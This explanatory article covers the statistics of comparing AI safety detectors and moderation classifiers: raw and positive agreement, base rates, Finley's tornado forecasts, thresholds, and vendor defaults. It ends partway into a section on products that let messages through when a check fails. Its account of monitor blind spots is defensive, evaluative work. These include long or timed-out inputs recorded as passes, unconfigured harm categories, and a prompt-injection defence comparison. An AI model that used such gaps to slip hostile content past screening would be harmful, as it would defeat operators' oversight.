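# Why Two Safety Detectors That Rarely Flag Anything Appear to Agree

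## What it means to compare two detectors

Services that carry people's messages to one another or to a language model commonly use software to screen them for harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes safety classifiers as a widespread practice in most chat applications. A safety classifier is a model, often a small one, that only sorts text or images into harmful and harmless. A guard model is a language model trained for the same task. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives a written policy and an item and returns a verdict. All three are detectors, which are systems that give each item one of two verdicts, flag or pass.

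A service may block a flagged message or put it in a moderator's queue. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder response, in which a less capable model answers when a classifier flags a biology question to the company's Claude Fable 5 model. A detector can flag something harmless (a false alarm) or pass something harmful (a miss).

### From a score to a verdict

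Many detectors compute a score and flag an item if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can use, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no field labeled "flagged" for each of 13 categories of harm. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not disclose its thresholds. The same message with a score of 0.62 is flagged under a threshold of 0.5 but passes under a threshold of 0.7. Operators often choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold at the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages.

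A detector can use a rule other than a score threshold to decide what to flag. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety API, Tuteliq Detect, on synthetic messages. A consultancy, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned and paid for the study. The API returns a risk score and a recommended action. Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged when the API recommended that someone act on it, and as passed when the API reported no risk or only recorded the message. For English messages about gambling harm, the risk score separated harmful from harmless perfectly, but the action rule passed 14.4% of the harmful ones. Comparing two detectors' verdicts therefore means comparing both their scoring models and their cutting rules, and a disagreement may come from either.

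### Why nearly every verdict is a pass

One reason most deployed detectors flag very little is that there is very little to flag. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods mature. At the estimated rate, a detector that flagged all the messages with suicidal indicators and no others would pass 9,995 of every 10,000 messages.

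The other reason is that each false alarm takes up a moderator's time or turns away an ordinary user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting this to frustrate legitimate users, and it did. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models told reporters that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Detectors that have to run on all traffic end up flagging very little of it. For example, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a defence against prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

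A detector can achieve a low false-alarm rate by flagging almost nothing, so a low rate proves little by itself. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners for malicious "skill" files, which coding agents load as instructions. One scanner raised only 11 false alarms on 1,500 harmless files, but at the same setting it missed more than four in five malicious ones. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 screened genetic sequences for hazards. It returned only one verdict other than "allow", and that was for a harmless sequence, on the grounds that it contained invalid characters.

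Some models lean towards flagging rather than passing. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave a range of language models and guard models the same items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Probably nobody would run Llama-3.1-8B on live traffic, because it would flag most of what people write. OLMo-2-7B could stay in use for a long time, because people don't complain when it passes their harmful messages.

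### Comparing detectors without an answer key

The natural way to assess a detector is to check its verdicts against the truth. On live traffic this takes a lot of work, because if five messages in 10,000 are harmful, a person must read thousands to find a few. Human readers can also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether its models' responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases. So people often compare two detectors with each other instead, for different purposes.

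Developers may compare two detectors when replacing an old one with a new one. In Anthropic's biology update, for example, the purpose was for the new classifier to disagree with the old one on many requests. Developers can measure the size of such a change by counting the changed verdicts, without labelling any messages, but they can't tell from the count whether the flags that disappeared were false. Anthropic therefore also checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content.

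Researchers also check one judge against another, hoping the two will agree. To check the benchmark's labels, Hu had two models from different vendors relabel 150 of its items without seeing the existing labels. Tuzhykov had a language model judge every test message, then personally reviewed the ones where the judge disagreed with the label or was unsure. This procedure finds errors that only one party makes but misses errors that both make.

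Two detectors will disagree on some items because of noise alone. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages to the same release of the same API three times, and 74 of them (3.2%) received a different decision in at least one run. A difference of that size between two products would mean little if each product's own decisions varied as much between runs.

In the remaining common case, an operator has one detector and wants to know what a second layer would add. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) explains that the answer depends on how the two detectors are combined. Under *confirmation*, the second detector checks only items the first has flagged, and the system flags an item only if both detectors do (R ∧ A, where R is the first detector's verdict and A is the second's). Under *screening*, the second detector checks only items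 the first has passed, and the system flags an item if either detector does (R ∨ A). Confirmation can remove false alarms but cannot recover misses. Screening can recover misses but adds the second detector's false alarms to the first's.

### The two-by-two table

All of these comparisons start from the same four counts. In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, two detectors, A and B, screen the same 10,000 messages.

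| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A flags** | 3 (*a*) | 56 (*b*) | 59 |
| **A passes** | 50 (*c*) | 9,891 (*d*) | 9,941 |
| **Total** | 53 | 9,947 | 10,000 |

A detector's *flag rate* is the share of all items it flags, rightly or wrongly. The rate is 0.59% for A (59 in 10,000 items) and 0.53% for B.

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the two give the same verdict:

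(*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = (3 + 9,891) / 10,000 = 98.94%.

*Positive agreement* measures the overlap of the flags alone and leaves out the items that both detectors pass:

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 6 / (6 + 56 + 50) = 6 / 112 = 5.4%.

The second formula is easier to understand as a count of flags. A issued 59 flags and B issued 53, for a total of 112. Six of those flags, three from each detector, were on messages that both detectors flagged. The other 106 were on messages that only one of them flagged.

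So the same table yields 98.94% and 5.4%, and both figures are correct. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the two measures with a case in which they hardly differ. Two obstetricians each read 20 traces of a baby's heart rate. Both called 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and on the other 3 only the second doctor saw an abnormality. Raw agreement is 17 in 20, or 85%, and positive agreement is 80%. Abnormal readings were common there, 30% for one doctor and 45% for the other. When flags are rare, the shared passes dominate raw agreement and the two figures can drift very far apart. (Positive agreement goes by several other names, among them the Dice or Sørensen coefficient and the F1 score.)

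Nothing so far has required anyone to know which messages were harmful. Suppose now that someone does know, and that 10 of the 10,000 were:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 0 | 50 | 50 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of items that are in fact harmful, here 10 in 10,000 or 0.1%. It depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's figures are 0.05% of messages for suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.15% of weekly users for conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures prevalence at Pinterest by views, so a harmful post with a large audience weighs more than one that nobody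 opened.

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. A's sensitivity is 90% (9 of 10) and B's is 30% (3 of 10). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, which is 0.5% (50 of 9,990) for both.

A and B are thus very unequal detectors. One catches three times as much harm as the other, and yet their flag rates are nearly the same. The reason is in a formula that Dobi and colleagues use to trace how labelling errors distort a measured prevalence:

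flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

The first term is 0.09% for A and 0.03% for B, and the second is 0.50% for both. False alarms make up most of what either detector flags, 50 of A's 59 flags and 50 of B's 53, so the difference in sensitivity barely changes the total. This can happen even to a detector with a low false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

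The table with the true labels also shows what B is worth as a second layer. If B is used to confirm A's flags, it removes all 50 of A's false alarms but also discards six of A's nine catches. If B is used to screen the messages A passed, it adds 50 false alarms and catches nothing new. An operator who saw only the first table might well have mistaken the 50 messages that only B flagged for harms that A had missed.

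Rounding to whole numbers hides some detail in an example this small. Suppose the same two detectors screen 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and their errors are independent given the truth. This means that once we know whether a message is harmful, A's verdict gives no further information about B's. B then catches 30 harmful messages that A misses, and both miss another 70. Raw agreement is still 98.94%, and positive agreement is 5.3%.

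### Same verdicts, same flags, right verdicts

People who quote a single agreement figure for two detectors may have any of several questions in mind. Raw agreement measures how often the detectors give the same verdict, and A and B nearly always do. Positive agreement measures how much their flags overlap, and A and B seldom flag the same items. Neither figure measures accuracy, because neither formula uses information about whether the items are harmful.

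Two detectors can agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose they screen 100 messages, four of which are harmful, and both react to violent words. They flag the same four harmless remarks by people playing a shooting game and miss the four harmful messages, which are politely worded threats.

| | Both flag | Only one flags | Both pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Harmless** | 4 | 0 | 92 |

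Raw agreement is 100% and so is positive agreement. Sensitivity is zero, and every flag is false.

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an AI system will read. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares a defence against it with and without an extra review by a language model. The two versions gave the same flag-or-pass verdict on all 5,000 requests, flagging the same 178 harmless ones and passing the same 182 malicious ones. They agreed because the system's rules did not let the review model lower a verdict, although it proposed milder verdicts for some requests. If the rules had allowed this, false alarms would have fallen to 121 and misses would have risen to 215. The review did turn 1,492 referrals to a human reviewer into outright denials. This is a large change in practice, but it doesn't affect the comparison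 when both outcomes count as a flag.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, but it doesn't reveal the errors that both detectors make. If two detectors give different verdicts on a message that is either harmful or not, exactly one of them is wrong. Their combined errors therefore equal the number of disagreements plus twice the number of messages that both get wrong. In the 10,000-message example, A makes 51 errors and B makes 57. These 108 errors consist of 106 disagreements and one harmful message that both passed, which counts twice. The verdicts are enough to identify the 106 disagreements, but finding the shared miss requires reading the 9,891 messages that both detectors passed.

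## How rare flags and rare harm produce high agreement

The raw agreement of 98.94% between detectors A and B is weak evidence that they do much the same job, because anyone could predict that figure to within about one percentage point from their flag rates alone. Within that range, the figure depends mostly on the harmless messages, because there are so many of them.

### Agreement from flag rates alone

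Suppose two detectors flag messages at random. One flags a share *f*₁ of all messages and the other a share *f*₂, and neither's verdicts have any bearing on the other's. The chance that both flag a given message is *f*₁ × *f*₂, and the chance that both pass it is (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂). Adding the two gives the agreement to expect from independent detectors:

expected agreement = *f*₁*f*₂ + (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂).

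Two detectors that flag messages at random, independently of each other, agree more often as their flag rates fall below 50%. If each flags 50% of messages, they agree on 50%. If each flags 5%, they agree on 90.5%, because both flag 0.25% and both pass 90.25%. If each flags 1%, they agree on 98.02%. Out of 10,000 messages, the detectors that flag 1% would, on average, both flag one message and both pass 9,801.

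Evans (2022), in *Chance corrected agreement*, ran this calculation for every rate from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000. The results form a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at 50% and values close to 100% at both ends. To check whether the curve appears only when raters are guessing, Evans simulated pairs of scores with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and converted each score to a yes or a no using a cutoff that he moved in steps. The curve was still U-shaped when the scores were correlated, but it became shallower as the correlation rose.

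Evans concludes that nobody should ever use raw agreement as a coefficient of agreement. That may go a little too far, since raw agreement still shows how many verdicts would change if one detector replaced another. But it can't show whether two detectors that rarely flag anything are responding to the same things.

Real detectors are seldom independent, so it helps to know how far agreement can move once the flag rates are fixed. Call the share of items that both detectors flag *o*, for overlap. One detector alone then flags *f*₁ − *o*, and the other alone flags *f*₂ − *o*. Those are all the disagreements, so

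raw agreement = 1 − *f*₁ − *f*₂ + 2*o*.

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two flag rates. It can be as small as zero, provided that the two rates add up to no more than 100%. Putting these two extremes into the formula gives the limits:

- lowest possible agreement: 1 − *f*₁ − *f*₂
- highest possible agreement: 1 − |*f*₁ − *f*₂|

For two detectors with the same flag rate, the limits work out as follows.

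| Flag rate of each | They never flag the same item | They are independent | They flag exactly the same items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 98.02% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.80% | 100% |

If one detector flags only threats and another flags only drug sales, and each flags 1% of messages but never the same one, they still agree on the 98% of messages that neither flags. That is only two percentage points below perfect agreement.

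Unequal flag rates limit how often two detectors can agree. Suppose one detector flags 1% of messages, and another flags those same messages plus another 4% of all messages. Their flags overlap as much as the rates allow, but they agree on only 96% of messages, which is less than the threat detector and the drug detector do. Ranking pairs of detectors by raw agreement therefore partly ranks them by how little they flag.

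Flag rates this low are common in practice. The defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a refusal rate of 0.05%, so it would agree on at least 99.9% of items with any other detector that had the same flag rate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them for breaking its rules. A removal isn't quite the same as a detector's flag, because human reviewers also take part in enforcement. Still, another system that removed less than 1% would agree with Meta's on more than 98% of content, even if it removed entirely different posts.

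### How rare harm is on live services

The other number that matters is prevalence, and a few companies publish estimates of it.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 as 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. Prevalence of violent and graphic content had risen by 0.05 percentage points since the end of 2025, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

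These percentages are shares of views, as at Pinterest, and they exclude anything Meta removed before anyone saw it. Meta describes prevalence as a measure of the violating views it failed to prevent. A detector that checks every post at upload also checks the posts that are removed before anyone sees them, so the share of harmful posts among those it checks could be much higher. For the rarest kinds of violation, Meta's reviewers often find too few examples in their samples for a precise estimate, and the company can give only an upper limit.

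An estimate also depends on the people who label the samples. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.

Published figures for conversations with language models are of the same order. Besides its figures for psychosis and suicidal thoughts, OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could badly distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality was the most common, appearing in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.08%). Severe potential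 to distort actions appeared in 1 in 6,000.

The model Claude Opus 4.5 made those ratings, so 1 in 1,300 is, strictly speaking, a detector's flag rate. Anthropic validated the ratings against human labels, but with so few flags, even a small false positive rate could account for much of the total. Anthropic also stresses that it measured the potential for harm and could not confirm actual harm.

Anthropic's study also shows how much prevalence can vary within one service. Between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations contained mild cases, so prevalence depends heavily on how severe a case must be to count. It also depends on the subject. The rate of what Anthropic calls disempowerment potential was close to zero for software development and about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. Two detectors could therefore show quite different levels of agreement on coding questions and on relationship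 questions, even if neither detector changed.

### Agreement on harmful and harmless messages

Every message is either harmful or harmless, so the messages on which two detectors agree also fall into those two groups. Raw agreement is the average of the agreement in each group, weighted by the group's size:

raw agreement = prevalence × agreement on harmful items + (1 − prevalence) × agreement on harmless items.

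At a prevalence of 0.1%, what happens on harmless messages counts 999 times as much as what happens on harmful ones.

The example pair shows the effect. Because the errors of A and B are independent given the truth, the formula for independent detectors applies within each group, with sensitivities (90% and 30%) or false positive rates (0.5% for both) in place of flag rates:

- agreement on harmful messages: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%
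- agreement on harmless messages: 0.005 × 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.995 = 99.005%

In whole messages, the counts are these.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 270 | 630 | 30 | 70 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 25 | 4,970 | 4,970 | 989,035 | 999,000 |
| **All** | 295 (*a*) | 5,600 (*b*) | 5,000 (*c*) | 989,105 (*d*) | 1,000,000 |

Detectors A and B agree on 98.94% of the 1,000,000 messages, since both flag 295 and neither flags 989,105. On harmful messages, they agree only about a third of the time, and in 70 of those 340 agreements both detectors miss the harm.

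The harmful messages could hardly have changed the raw agreement between A and B. It would have been 98.91% if the two had disagreed about every harmful message and 99.01% if they had agreed about every one, and both figures round to 99%.

It might seem that A and B agree so often because both of them do, to some extent, detect harm. That does create a real link between their verdicts. B flags 5% of the messages that A flags but only 0.5% of those that A passes, a tenfold difference. Yet two random detectors with the same flag rates would agree on 98.89% of messages, so this tenfold difference adds about 0.05 percentage points. (If A and B also tended to miss the same harmful messages, the counts in the top row would change, but raw agreement would still stay between 98.91% and 99.01%.)

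An operator without labels can see a similar imbalance in the verdicts. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement is also a weighted average of positive agreement and negative agreement. Negative agreement is the counterpart for passes and equals 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*). Positive agreement is weighted by the detectors' average share of flags, and negative agreement by their average share of passes. For A and B, positive agreement is 5.3% with a weight of 0.56%, and negative agreement is 99.47% with a weight of 99.44%.

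### Replacing a detector with nothing

An agreement statistic can be tested by replacing one detector with a null detector, which passes everything, and seeing whether the statistic gets worse. If the null detector replaces B, it disagrees with A only on the messages A flags, which are 5,895 in a million. Raw agreement therefore rises from 98.94% to 99.41%.

By this measure, A agrees more with a detector that never flags anything than with B, which catches 300 harmful messages. A and B agree on 1 − *f*₁ − *f*₂ + 2*o* of all messages, and A and the null detector agree on 1 − *f*₁. A therefore agrees more with the null detector whenever *f*₂ is greater than 2*o*, that is, whenever A flags fewer than half of the messages that B flags. In the example, A flags 295 of B's 5,295, or about 6%, which is well below half.

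The null detector is also more accurate than both A and B. In a million messages it makes 1,000 errors, all of them misses, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A makes 5,095 errors and B makes 5,695. Despite its higher accuracy, the null detector finds no harmful messages. American scientists once had a long argument over the same arithmetic after one of them published a percentage of this kind.

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, generally twice a day. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes. Finley published the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which was generally above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools his results for March, April and May into one table.

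| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of the 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 (96.6%) were correct. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching example from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the same counts.

Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. A person who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the passage, in which Gilbert says this method works "without any study of the meteorological record". Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, and objected only to counting a correct forecast of a rare event the same as one of an ordinary day.

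The counts support him on both points. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of his other forecasts, so he clearly had some ability to predict them. But more than half of his tornado forecasts were wrong, so he still scored lower than a forecaster who knew nothing. B scores lower than the null detector for the same reason.

Murphy's results by month and length of forecast illustrate the condition. In March, tornadoes followed only 6 of Finley's 43 tornado forecasts. 94.3% of all his forecasts that month were correct, but the same counts give 98.3% for a constant forecast of "no tornado". Gilbert claimed that the constant forecast scored higher in every period that Finley had published. That is true for each month as a whole, but not for the eight-hour forecasts in May, when 8 of Finley's 10 tornado forecasts came true and he scored 98.6% to the constant forecast's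 97.5%.

Another critic, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, objected instead to averaging the success rates of "heterogeneous classes of predictions". His objection also applies to A and B, whose 98.94% agreement is an average of 34% and 99.005%. The average doesn't usefully describe either group of messages, and it is close to 99.005% only because nearly all messages belong to the second group.

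Gilbert's own remedy was to leave out the days on which nobody forecast a tornado and none came. He divided the 28 successes by the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or seen, which gives 22.8%. Statisticians now know this ratio as the Jaccard coefficient, and Vanbelle and colleagues show that it can be converted directly into positive agreement, which for Finley's table is 37%. But Gilbert wasn't satisfied with his ratio either, because its value depends on whether the event is common or rare. (He went on to subtract the successes that a random forecaster could expect, an early form of the correction for chance in coefficients such as kappa.)

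### The same detectors on a balanced test set

Gilbert's worry about his ratio applies to both agreement measures for detectors. Researchers often compare detectors on test sets with far more harm than live traffic. In Hu's *Safety-Flag*, for example, about half the test set is harmful. If A and B keep their sensitivities and false positive rates, and only the mix of messages changes, their agreement changes as follows.

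| Prevalence | Raw agreement, A and B | Raw agreement, A and null detector | Positive agreement, A and B | Share of all flags that are false |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 98.94% | 99.41% | 5.3% | 89% |
| 1% | 98.35% | 98.61% | 24.9% | 45% |
| 10% | 92.50% | 90.55% | 41.9% | 7% |
| 50% | 66.50% | 54.75% | 44.6% | 1% |

Raw agreement falls by a third between live traffic and the balanced set. At a prevalence of 50%, harmful and harmless messages count equally, so raw agreement is the average of 34% on harmful messages and 99.005% on harmless ones, or 66.5%. The flag rates also differ more, at 45% for A and 15% for B, which makes the difference between the detectors easy to see. The null detector agrees with A more often than B does only when prevalence is below about 2%.

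Overall agreement depends on prevalence because A and B agree much less on harmful messages than on harmless ones. If they agreed equally often on both, prevalence would make no difference. Evans found something similar in an early simulation, where he made his second rater match the first at the same fixed rate for positive and negative verdicts, and the U-shaped curve disappeared. He called the set-up "completely artificial", and for safety detectors it would be. Most detectors easily pass a soup recipe, but a politely worded threat is hard to recognise, so detectors of different quality will usually disagree more about harmful messages.

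Positive agreement moves in the opposite direction, from about 5% to about 45%, because false alarms make up a much smaller share of flags in the balanced set. In live traffic, A and B together issue 1,200 flags on harmful messages (900 from A and 300 from B). Of these, 540 are on messages that both detectors flagged, an overlap of 45%. They also issue 9,990 flags on harmless messages. Their errors there are independent, so only 50 of these flags are on messages that both flagged, an overlap of 0.5%. Positive agreement is the average of 45% and 0.5%, weighted by the number of flags in each group. At a prevalence of 0.1%, false alarms make up 89% of the flags, so the average is 5.3%. In the balanced set, they make up less than 1%, so the average stays close to 45%.

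A catches 270 of the 300 harmful messages that B catches, so the 5% positive agreement in live traffic is nearly as poor a measure of the detectors' overlap on harm as the 98.94% was.

How far this applies to a real system depends on its false alarms. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Meta, by contrast, estimated that around 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026.

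The example pair resembles that if both false positive rates fall from 0.5% to 0.01% and everything else stays the same. A then flags about 1,000 messages in a million, and 90% of those flags are right. Positive agreement rises to 39%, much closer to the overlap on harmful messages. Raw agreement also rises, to 99.91%, so B now agrees with A slightly more often than the null detector does, at 99.90%. But A and B still agree on just 34% of the harmful messages, and B still misses 700 in every 1,000.

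A measure that scores harmful and harmless items separately doesn't change with the proportion of harmful items. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed one in November 1884, also in response to Finley. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had forecast one. Finley scored 0.523, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" scores zero. For detectors, this measure is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is 0.895 for A, 0.295 for B and zero for the null detector, whether 0.1% or 50% of the messages are harmful. Someone has to label the messages to calculate it. It also compares each detector with the correct labels, not with the other detector, so it can't show how much the two overlap.

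Even these separate rates stay fixed only if the test set contains the same kinds of harmful and harmless messages as live traffic, and many test sets don't. OpenAI fills its pre-release tests with difficult conversations and warns that the error rates in them don't represent ordinary traffic. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful messages in live use may catch far fewer in such a test. When agreement on a benchmark differs from agreement in production, the cause may be the share of harmful items, their difficulty or both, and the two overall agreement figures aren't enough to tell which.

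## How thresholds and fallback verdicts add to the agreement

Operators can unintentionally raise agreement between detectors when they set thresholds, switch categories of harm on or off, or decide what the system records if a detector gives no usable answer. The usual choices move messages into cell *d* of the two-by-two table, which counts the messages that both detectors pass. This raises raw agreement even though neither detector has become better at recognising harm.

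### Raising the threshold

Suppose two detectors score every message, and the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Each detector's scores then follow a bell curve, and a message that scores high on one tends to score above average on the other, with many exceptions. Each detector flags its highest-scoring messages, and the thresholds are set so that both flag the same share. Moving the thresholds changes that share but not the scores.

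If each detector flags the half of messages it scores highest, both flag a third of all messages, both pass another third, and they disagree on the rest. Raw agreement and positive agreement are both about 67%. If each flags only its top 1%, then out of 10,000 messages both flag 13, each flags 87 that the other passes, and both pass 9,813. Raw agreement rises to 98.3% and positive agreement falls to 13%.

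| Share that each detector flags | Raw agreement | Positive agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 86% | 32% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 5% |

The previous section explains why raw agreement rises. Positive agreement falls because of how the scores are distributed. A message that only just reaches the first detector's threshold for the top 1% scores 2.33 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, the second detector's scores for such messages average half that, or 1.16. Individual scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.87, so only about 9% of these messages reach the second detector's threshold, which is also 2.33. Messages with higher first scores are more likely to reach it, which raises the figure for the whole top 1% to 13%.

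When each detector flags its top half, the threshold is the average score. A message right at the first detector's threshold also has an average expected score on the second, so the second detector has a 50% chance of flagging it. As the threshold rises above the average, the expected second score rises only half as fast, so the gap between them grows.

The detectors are equally closely related at both settings. Their overlap is about 1.3 times what two unrelated detectors would show at the 50% setting, and about 13 times at the 1% setting. But an operator who looked only at positive agreement would think they had become less similar, and one who looked only at raw agreement would think they had become more similar.

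Real scores need not be jointly normal. If some messages are so blatant that both detectors give them nearly the maximum score, the overlap among the highest scores could stay large. An operator who has kept the scores can check this without labels by computing positive agreement at several thresholds.

### Default thresholds and middle labels

Many operators probably keep the vendor's default threshold. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to language models, filters both prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). The default threshold is medium for all four categories, so the filter blocks medium- and high-severity content and lets low-severity content through, as Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* states.

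Low-severity content can still be harmful or relevant. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A filter that can only block should probably pass this message, because blocking it would leave the person without an answer, but a detector meant to direct people in distress to a helpline should flag it. Two blocking filters with defaults like Microsoft's would agree on such messages because of their thresholds.

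Google Cloud's screening service, Model Armor, has three settings. The *Model Armor overview* explains that "Low and above" flags anything with at least a low likelihood of a violation, while "High" flags only near-certain violations. It recommends "High" for certain production environments, where the risk of false positives is very low. "High" also produces the fewest flags, so it gives the highest guaranteed agreement with any other detector that flags little.

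Defaults can also differ within one company. The Azure AI Studio page gives low as the default threshold for DALL-E, an image generator, while Microsoft's list of default safety policies gives medium for image-generation models. The first default would block a low-severity image that the second would allow.

Language-model judges often use a middle label where a classifier would give a middle score. A judge that reads biology questions might answer "harmful", "safe" or "dual use", with "dual use" covering knowledge that could help make either a medicine or a weapon. To compare two such judges as detectors, someone has to decide whether "dual use" counts as a flag or a pass.

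| | Judge 2: harmful | Judge 2: dual use | Judge 2: safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Judge 1: harmful** | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Judge 1: dual use** | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| **Judge 1: safe** | 1 | 66 | 823 |

The judges chose the same label for 857 questions, or 85.7%. If "dual use" counts as a pass, both judges flag 4 questions, each flags 6 alone, and both pass 984, so raw agreement rises to 98.8%. Most of the judges' disagreements, 131 in all, were between "dual use" and "safe", and counting "dual use" as a pass turns them into agreements. If "dual use" counts as a flag instead, raw agreement is 86.6%. Positive agreement hardly changes, at 40% when "dual use" is a pass and 39% when it is a flag.

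### Harms outside the policy

A detector doesn't flag categories of harm it isn't configured to check. OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces Guardrails, a software package that puts safety checks around calls to a language model. Its sample configuration runs a moderation check for two categories, hate and violence, although OpenAI's Moderation API covers 13. A developer who copied the sample would have no moderation check for self-harm.

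Suppose two detectors both have self-harm switched off, and 500 messages in a million show suicidal thoughts, the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. Unless those messages trigger another category, the detectors agree on all 500. If one detector then had the category switched on and caught every such message, raw agreement would fall by 0.05 percentage points. Anyone using raw agreement as a quality target would count this as a slight decline.

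A written policy can have the same effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested guard models in partnership with NVIDIA. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes the policy the company wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of OpenAI models that judge content against whatever policy they receive. The policy lists nine kinds of violation and defines safe as "anything else". Political disinformation isn't among the nine, so a judge that followed the policy would normally have to call it safe. NVIDIA's prompt for one of its guard models lists 23 unsafe categories, including misinformation, "Needs Caution" and "Other". Two judges that read a message the same way could therefore return different verdicts under these two policies.

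Some operators may also tell a judge to pass a message when in doubt. Suppose 300 of 10,000 messages are borderline. Without the instruction, two judges each flag half of these independently, so they agree on about 150. With it, both pass all 300. Raw agreement rises by about 1.5 percentage points, although the judges are still unsure about all 300 messages.

### Messages that neither detector judged

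Unlike a pass given under an instruction to pass when in doubt, a fallback verdict involves no judgement by the detector. Suppose a user uploads a very long document with a malicious instruction near the end. The first detector returns an error because the document is too long, and the service records a pass. The second detector times out while reading it, and the service records another pass. The document goes in cell *d* and counts towards raw agreement as if both detectors had reached the same conclusion.

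Several widely available products let a message through when a check fails:

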